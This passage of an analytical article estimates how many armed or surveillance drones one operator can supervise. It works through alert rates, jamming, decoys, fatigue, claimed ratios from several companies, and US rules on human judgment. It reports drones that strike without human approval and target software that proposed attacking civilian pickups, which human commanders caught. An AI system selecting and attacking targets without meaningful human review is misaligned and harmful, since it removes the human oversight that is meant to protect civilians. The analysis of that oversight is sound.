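Ukrainian soldiers have exploited the first rule. According to an officer in the 112th Separate Territorial Defense Brigade, some Russian drones turn back when jammed and go forward again when the jamming stops (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026, *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*). By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. A fan-out study that counts moving drones would record this one as active the whole time.

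The same unit has also sent drones false commands while posing as their operator. For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controller and fall to the ground. Control therefore depends on commands coming from the real operator, not only on the link appearing to work.

The best medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces carry backup navigation that takes over when weather, terrain or jamming cuts off the operator, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). Some navigate by matching the terrain below. Another Trench Art article describes software that can steer an explosive drone to its target after the operator loses contact. Small quadcopters began receiving it on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Both technologies lengthen the time a drone can work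 alone, but neither lets the operator call off an attack that has become a mistake.

Other drones have no control link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of the Russian Molniya attack drone that has no control antenna and uses a camera and an onboard computer to navigate, search and attack without an operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets alone. Jamming gives little protection against such weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that they still hit Kyiv despite two jamming systems that block drones guided by satellite navigation or radio.

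One person could launch any number of these drones, but nobody supervises them after launch, so the number launched is not a fan-out in any useful sense.

**Holding fire.** A rule that drones may not attack without a link keeps a person in control but reduces the time they can attack by a known amount. If a jammer blocks the link for 30 percent of a mission in long stretches, a team of 12 drones can attack for only 70 percent of the mission. Without the rule, a 30-second veto window gives much less protection than it appears to, because the operator cannot veto attacks while the link is down. The operator in the earlier example checked about 68 percent of announcements with a perfect link, but would check only about 48 percent if the link were down for 30 percent of the time.

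The serious objection to holding fire when the link is lost is that an opponent can stop every attack by jamming, which pressures a unit to abandon the rule when it matters most. But where the performance threshold is based on wrong identifications, the rule allows an estimate based on operator approval to remain valid without the link.

The other approach is to make the link harder to break. In a 2026 test in Oklahoma, the US company Shield AI used one aircraft, a V-BAT, to relay messages between a ground station and several Hornet drones made by Destinus. According to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*, a relay at altitude can maintain contact when range or jamming blocks the direct path. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* reports that a Hornet received a new target location in flight and planned its own route there, but the operator kept the decision to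 attack. In a later test in Spain, which Shield AI (2026) announced in June, the drone made its final manoeuvre on the operator's command.

Shield AI presents the software as suited to jammed environments but does not report jamming the link in these flights, so the tests are stronger evidence that a relay can work than that it can resist attack. If every Hornet depends on one V-BAT as a relay, losing that aircraft cuts off the whole team, so a fan-out estimate that relies on the relay should include the time needed to replace it.

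Drones can also cooperate during an outage. *GURU* describes trials in a US programme called CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including when communications were offline and satellite navigation was unavailable. While communications are offline, the commander cannot correct anything, so supervision consists only of setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards.

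### An environment that does not react

People under observation respond to drones by hiding, moving and setting out decoys, whereas a maze does not change when a robot enters it. The alert rate in combat therefore depends partly on what those people want the drones to see.

Decoys increase the number of false alerts. The drone in the original example searches 4 square kilometres and raises 11.9 alerts an hour. If the opponent places two decoys in each square kilometre and the detector reports 90 percent of them, the same share as for real targets, the drone raises another 7.2 alerts an hour. The time between alerts then falls to 188 seconds, and the ceiling drops from 16 drones to 10.

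A good decoy also takes longer to check. If the operator needs 40 seconds for a decoy and 20 for anything else, the average check takes about 27.5 seconds and the ceiling falls to 7 drones. The earlier assumption that the operator judges every alert correctly also becomes less plausible.

Camouflage raises the estimate because the detector misses more targets and so produces fewer alerts. If camouflage cuts the share of targets that the detector reports from 90 to 45 percent, each drone produces about 10.1 alerts an hour and the ceiling rises from 16 to 18 drones per operator. An analyst who sees the alert rate fall during an operation should therefore check the detector before assigning more drones to the operator.

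CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* credits target recognition software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but says the models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate as opponents adapt. If the software sometimes sees through a disguise that fools the operator, human approval is not always a reliable check on it, and when the two disagree, it may be worth looking again from a different angle.

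Decoys and camouflage add to the errors that detectors already make in the field. Barr and colleagues cite work by Manzini and Murphy in which models that did well on standard test images mistook tree limbs and rocks for people.

The opponent also affects where drones fly. The Ukrainian officer showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of flight paths on which Russian drones began to avoid the unit's position after it deployed a jamming system. Detours leave a drone less time to search, and if the operator has to plan them, they add interactions that a trial over undefended ground would not include.

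Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst interviewed for the same article, said that "any advantage you get is temporary". A measured neglect time also stays valid only temporarily. Designers respond by collecting new images and retraining their detectors. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts see recent Russian daytime attacks partly as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use. A unit should remeasure its alert rate whenever the detector or the opponent's methods change, because the old figure may be too high or too low.

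### Averaged performance

In the maze experiments, an operator could make up for one lost robot by collecting one more object. A correct strike does not make up for a strike on civilians or friendly troops, so an average that combines the two can look good even when the operator has made the most serious errors.

An operator who supervises 12 drones and must approve every alert checks about 87 false alerts an hour. If they wrongly approve one in a hundred, the team acts on a wrong identification about every 70 minutes. To keep such errors to one in 100 hours, the operator could wrongly approve only one in about 8,700 false alerts. A small trial cannot show that level of reliability, and a threshold such as 90 percent confidence of avoiding failure is far below it.

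How long the check takes also depends on its purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that international humanitarian law requires human judgement to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions in attack. Twenty seconds may be enough to decide whether a vehicle is a tank. If the operator also has to look for people nearby and consider the likely harm, the check might take 60 seconds, and the ceiling would fall from 16 drones to 6.

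US policy does not specify how long that check should take. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal notes that what counts as appropriate remains unclear, especially where jamming interferes with communications.

Mistakes may also go uncounted. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their own communications, then searched for and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Whether or not the test happened, drones that work this way may leave no video or operator log. Their error rate would then be unknown, and a unit could not tell whether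 they met any threshold for wrong identifications.

Restricting where and for how long a drone may act without review reduces the number of target look-alikes it can encounter. Shield AI, for example, tested zones that its aircraft had to stay inside or keep out of.

In the original example, each drone makes about 8.3 false identifications an hour. If a drone may act alone for only five minutes, the chance that it makes at least one is about 50 percent. If the permitted area also has five look-alikes per square kilometre instead of 25, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Across 12 drones, however, the chance of at least one false identification is still about 81 percent, so a limit that is acceptable for one drone may not be acceptable for a team.

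Limits work best where the unit has good reason to believe that no civilians or friendly troops are present. They are weaker where people move in and out, because someone may enter an empty zone within ten minutes of launch.

**Expendable drones.** Another reply is that cheap drones need less careful supervision. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that its team accepted less capable vehicles because inexpensive ones allowed a larger swarm. If a unit can tolerate losing some drones, it can accept a lower performance threshold and leave them alone for longer.

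This argument is sound for the aircraft. Suppose each drone raises 12 alerts an hour and develops one fault an hour that takes five minutes to fix. The ceiling is 7 drones if the operator fixes every fault and 16 if the operator abandons faulty drones. Keeping 16 in operation then means losing about 16 an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a drone, how quickly the unit can replace it and what happens where it comes down.

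Striking the wrong target does the same harm however cheap the drone is. A unit that uses expendable drones therefore needs two thresholds, a low one for keeping aircraft in working order and a much stricter one for attacks. The stricter threshold will usually determine how many armed drones one person can supervise.

### A rested operator

Most of the experiments behind these models lasted between seven and 30 minutes. Barr and colleagues gave each person 20 minutes per search and divided the work into two sessions to limit fatigue. Their participants were mostly technology workers and computer science students. These conditions are sensible for comparing two systems, but they provide little evidence of how well an operator would perform six hours into a night shift near the front.

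Operators can also come under attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro* describes how Ukrainian marines used an aerial drone to carry an explosive robot across the river, where it destroyed a position used by Russian drone operators. If an operator takes shelter for ten minutes, the effect on the team is the same as losing the link for ten minutes, with most of the drones hovering and alerts queued.

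Soldiers at the front often have other work to do. The officer Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed valued soldiers who could both carry heavy equipment on their backs and solve complicated software problems. Those soldiers operate jammers, but a small drone crew may also have to move, set up antennas, change batteries, prepare aircraft and talk to other units.

An analyst can roughly allow for fatigue and other duties. If tiredness lengthens a check from 20 to 30 seconds, the ceiling falls from 16 drones to 11. If other duties also take up a quarter of the operator's time, each check effectively takes 40 seconds and the ceiling falls to 8. These values are illustrative, and a unit would have to measure its own. The calculation leaves out missed signs and poor judgements, which may matter more than slower work.

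Onboard detection is partly a response to this problem. CSIS argues that automatic identification eases the burden on people affected by fatigue, stress or uneven skills. Responding to occasional alerts is probably easier to sustain than watching live video for hours. But a tired operator may be more likely to accept whatever the software suggests, so a unit should test both how quickly people answer alerts late in a shift and whether they still reject false ones.

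Changing operators helps only if the handover works. If a new operator spends 20 seconds learning the state of each of 12 drones, the handover takes four minutes, during which nearly ten alerts arrive if the drones keep searching. The outgoing operator could keep answering alerts until the new one is ready, but this requires two people at the controls for part of every shift.

In practice, operators have been assigned far fewer drones than the ceilings suggest. *GURU* cites a 2019 statement by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. Barr and colleagues cite an older study in which operators with demanding control tasks worked effectively with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three in complex settings. In the interview with Rozouvan, Pavlenko said that Russian forces have difficulty using more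 than ten piloted drones at once against a distant area, but that limit applies to a whole attack and doesn't give a ratio of drones to people.

A unit also has to count the people who are not at the controls. Suppose one operator at a time supervises 12 drones around the clock in six-hour shifts, and two technicians maintain the aircraft. The unit needs four operators plus the two technicians, so it has two drones per person rather than 12.

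## Judging a claimed operator-to-drone ratio

"One operator controls twenty drones" could describe a soldier who launches twenty aircraft and never hears from them again, or one who checks every target that twenty aircraft report. To find out what a claim means and whether the evidence supports it:

1. Find out what the number counts: drones launched, drones active on average, or drones whose detections a person reviewed. Count the people too, including anyone who launches, repairs or recovers the aircraft.
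2. Identify what the operator decides. It could be where to search, which target to attack, whether to stop an attack the software has announced, or only when to start.
3. Get the alert rate and the checking time, along with the terrain and the confidence cut-off that produced them.
4. Ask how long drones waited for attention. If the operator had a veto window, ask what share of announcements they checked before the deadline.
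5. Ask whether anyone jammed the link during the trial, and what the drones did when they lost it.
6. Compare results for different team sizes to see whether performance was still rising when the trial stopped.

The number of drones launched can be much higher than the number working at any moment. Suppose a unit launches 20 of the hovering drones from the earlier example, each needing a 20-second check after an average of 300 seconds of searching. In the queue model, about 14 are searching at any moment, the operator is checking an alert from one, and the other five are waiting. The average wait is 99 seconds. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 20 drones per operator, while a researcher counting only those searching would report about 14.

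If the drones fly on after raising an alert, the claimed ratio and the alert rate together set a limit on how long the operator can spend on each one:

time available per alert = 3,600 seconds / (number of drones × alerts per drone per hour)

With 20 drones and 12 alerts per drone per hour, the operator has 15 seconds for each alert and no breaks. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator cannot properly check every target, even if the system is advertised as having human approval.

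A demonstration with a single team size cannot show the most drones one operator can supervise. The operator may manage 20 drones, but 12 might have found just as many targets. If performance was still rising at 20, the limit on that measure may be higher, though other measures may have worsened with fewer drones, as they did in the *FleetScape* trial.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The largest current US effort to raise the ratio is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for many uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's launch notice, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offers awards of up to $100 million. Companies work through increasingly difficult stages and drop out if they fail one.

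Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the notice that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A trial could test this by stopping at random moments and asking operators what particular drones are doing. The notice does not set a minimum score for such a test or a target number of vehicles per operator.

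On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains. The announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), gives no fleet size, alert rate, checking time or waiting time. The department also said the software lowers operator workload, but gave no measurement. It plans to publish the results when the challenge ends.

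There is no ratio to judge yet. When the results appear, they should list times separately for each type of vehicle, because a boat that holds its course for two hours can raise the average neglect time of a fleet whose quadcopters need help every minute.

The choice of operators will matter too. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the software should in theory let an ordinary service member without special training command a whole group. A test with the developers' own staff at the controls would not support that claim.

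Other companies' announcements are no more specific. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes SwarmMaster, a system intended to let aircraft work together under a single operator. In Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling "multiple" aircraft, which could mean as few as two.

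### Five drones and one tank

On a farm in Maryland, the US company Auterion flew five small quadcopters in a V formation towards a working British tank from the Cold War. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson watched the demonstration, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells her report in Ukrainian. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture, marked five points on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each following its own point, and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives.

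All five drones were active, and a person chose the target, so this is better evidence than a bare claim of "single-operator control". But the operator made only one decision about what to attack. The software did not have to find the tank or distinguish it from a tractor, so the demonstration gives no alert rate. It shows that one person can send five drones at one target, which is much easier than supervising five drones that are each looking for a different target.

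If there had been five separate targets, the operator would have needed 100 seconds to approve them all at 20 seconds per check, and the first approval would have been 80 seconds old when the last was ready. There would also be little time to cancel an attack. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, the drones would cover the last 200 metres in 10 seconds. Someone who saw a person walk behind the tank during that stretch would have less than 10 seconds to react, even if the drones still accepted a command to stop.

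In an earlier test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three Auterion drones that destroyed three inflatable tanks with live warheads, according to Defense and Munitions. Airmen, soldiers, sailors and marines took part in the operation, so the three-to-one ratio counts only the person at the controls, not the whole crew. Auterion has also flown two swarms of 11 drones each, but calculating a ratio for those 22 aircraft requires knowing how many people controlled them.

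The Florida test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 selected participants. In another round in June 2026, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. InternetUA reports that some companies' drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the human commanders refused. An official thought the drones were relying on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in the desert.

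This is evidence that human review can catch a serious mistake. To use it to judge a ratio, an analyst would also need to know how many proposals each commander reviewed, how long they had for each one, and how many wrong proposals they accepted.

The official called these commanders "on the loop", but also said that a commander confirms the choice of target, which would normally count as in-the-loop control. Anyone comparing claims should therefore ask what happens when the operator does nothing.

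### A Swedish strike test and Saab's swarm

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a Swedish drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. The test involved a single drone, so it supports no claim about how many drones one person can supervise.

If the map limited where the drone could attack, the person who drew it made the important decision before the drone chose a target. One person could draw a map for 50 drones as easily as for one. But as with the limits on area and time described earlier, every extra drone would make a wrong identification more likely.

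Saab, a Swedish aerospace company, developed control software for a surveillance swarm that Sweden unveiled in January 2025. A demonstration video showed ten quadcopters relaying footage from above snowy forests. A Saab spokesperson told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, that a single operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The article gives no alert rate, checking time or waiting time, but an analyst can work backwards from the ratio. Rearranging the neglect-time formula gives the shortest neglect time that would allow one operator to serve N drones:

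NT = (N − 1) × IT

For one operator to supervise ten drones, each drone must be able to work alone for at least nine times as long as one interaction takes. In the queue model, this neglect time must be about 12 times the interaction time to keep the operator's utilisation at 70 percent.

| Time to check one alert | Neglect time needed for a ceiling of 10 | Neglect time needed under the 70 percent rule |
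|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| 27.6 seconds (the average search task in Nehme's experiment) | 248 seconds | 331 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 540 seconds | 720 seconds |

Whether these times are plausible depends on the job. If the operator watches the video, the neglect time is close to zero and the claim fails. If onboard software searches the video and the operator checks its alerts, a drone covering 4 square kilometres an hour could raise up to one alert every 240 seconds, or 3.75 per square kilometre. The detector in the earlier example produced about three per square kilometre, so ten drones per operator is plausible over similar ground with 20-second checks. That ratio is probably not plausible over a town, where many more objects resemble targets.

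With 60-second checks, each drone could raise only one alert every 12 minutes. That rate may still be possible over empty forest. The spokesperson's claim of "one or more swarms" is harder to support. Two swarms of ten would require a neglect time of about 26 minutes under the 70 percent rule. Small swarm drones typically fly for only about 30 minutes, as Gosselin-Malo notes, so each could raise roughly one alert per flight.

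Batteries also affect how many people the swarm needs. To keep ten drones in the air with 30-minute flights, someone has to replace one every three minutes on average. If each replacement takes two minutes of work, that person is busy two-thirds of the time and cannot also be the operator. Counting both people, the ratio would be five drones per person instead of ten.

All these figures are for drones supervised individually. If the operator gives tasks only to the swarm as a whole, the formula sets no useful limit on the swarm's size, but the operator no longer knows what each drone is doing.

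### Ukrainian combat use

Combat is the most demanding test of a ratio, but reports from Ukraine describe very different practices. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes squads of armed drones that have attacked Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The drones use software from Swarmer, a US-based company, to decide among themselves which will attack first and when. Defense One (2026), however, describes Ukrainian units as operating one drone at a time.

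Auterion's drones in Ukraine also attack individually, even though the software guides them. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that the drones had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes, including hundreds in which software helped to identify the target. He said a human commander always checks the target before a strike. A spokesperson for Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment. The number of strikes is evidence of how widely Ukraine uses the technology, but not of how many drones each operator handled.

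OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* gives a clearer ratio, one operator to five drones. An operator named Sherstyuk indicated targets on a map and started a mission with two reconnaissance drones, two bombers, and a small drone to check the damage. The drones chose their own routes. When the bombers found their targets, Sherstyuk approved the attack and took a phone call while they carried it out.

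Five drones per operator is believable here because the mission needed very little from the operator once it had started. The phone call is a sign that he had spare time, but also that he was not watching for a reason to call off the strike. An estimate based on how busy he was would support adding drones, but not if he had to notice a change at the target.

### What the rules require

No state or armed force appears to have published a maximum number of drones per operator. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. In 2016, US diplomats told the United Nations that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

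According to Lawfare, Directive 3000.09, which sets this standard, determines which systems need an extra review and does not prohibit or permit any particular type of weapon. Many people mistake it for a ban. A system in which one person supervises 100 armed drones could therefore be acceptable under the directive if it met the other requirements.

A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. By early December the department did not appear to have published an update, which left the January 2023 version as the public standard. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An operator who has 15 seconds for a 20-second check arguably lacks that ability, but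 the memorandum includes no test of whether operators have enough time.

In June, a Senate committee proposed more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and receive adequate monitoring data. The military would record how each system selected its targets and log failures and near misses. Testers would have to try the systems against opponents who adapt.

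These rules would produce much of the evidence that current claims lack, including results under jamming if the testers used jamming. They would not set a ratio, and monitoring data could count as "adequate" and still be too much for one person to read. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office responsible for the tests.

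Another difficulty is how long an approval lasts. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake.

After 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 25 look-alikes per square kilometre, that area would contain nearly 8,000 objects the detector might confuse with a tank. The commander approved an attack on a formation in a known place, and attacking a tank somewhere in this larger area would be a different decision. An operator with one or two drones might have time to make that decision, but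 an operator with 20 may not.

International rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In September 2026, US and Russian opposition raised doubts that countries meeting in Geneva would agree on rules for autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

A maximum ratio would be easy to enforce, but no single number would suit every mission. In the earlier examples, 12 drones were manageable at the normal alert rate but far too many in a busy area. A minimum time for each decision, or a minimum share of announcements checked before the deadline, would better reflect what human judgment requires. Either rule would automatically allow fewer drones as alerts became more frequent.

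### The arguments over high ratios

Militaries want one operator to supervise several drones partly because they are short of people. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a year, and Defense One reports that US commanders cannot spare troops to fly drones one at a time. If each drone needs its own trained operator, a force can use only as many drones at once as it has operators, however many it buys. Using fewer operators also exposes fewer people to attack.

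Supporters also want more firepower per soldier. Defense and Munitions presents the Florida test as proof that one person can deliver combat power that once required whole formations. Donovan wants faster attacks at a higher tempo to overwhelm opponents. The case for a high ratio is strong for unarmed surveillance, because a mistake usually wastes some search time or loses a cheap aircraft.

Critics object most when the drones are armed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on automatic targeting without human control. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of states were interested in a treaty that would require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and prohibit those that target people. A high ratio can undermine that control even if the operator still approves every attack, because the operator has too little time to judge any of them. This can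 easily happen, since the operator in the earlier calculation had only 15 seconds per alert.

One reply is that careful human judgment also fails, as the title of Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) suggests, although Ramos, who served in a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment in autonomous weapons. Software that made fewer mistakes than a tired soldier could reduce harm even with little supervision. But a manufacturer would have to show that its software does this in realistic conditions, and the Chevrolet pickups are a reason not to assume it.

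The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. One person may be able to direct the flights of 20 drones while several others decide on attacks. Suppose the 20 drones raise 240 alerts an hour and each alert needs a 60-second check. Checking them takes four person-hours per hour of flight, so the unit needs at least four reviewers, or six if each is to stay below 70 percent utilisation. Six reviewers and the person directing the flights make a crew of seven for 20 drones, or about three drones per person.
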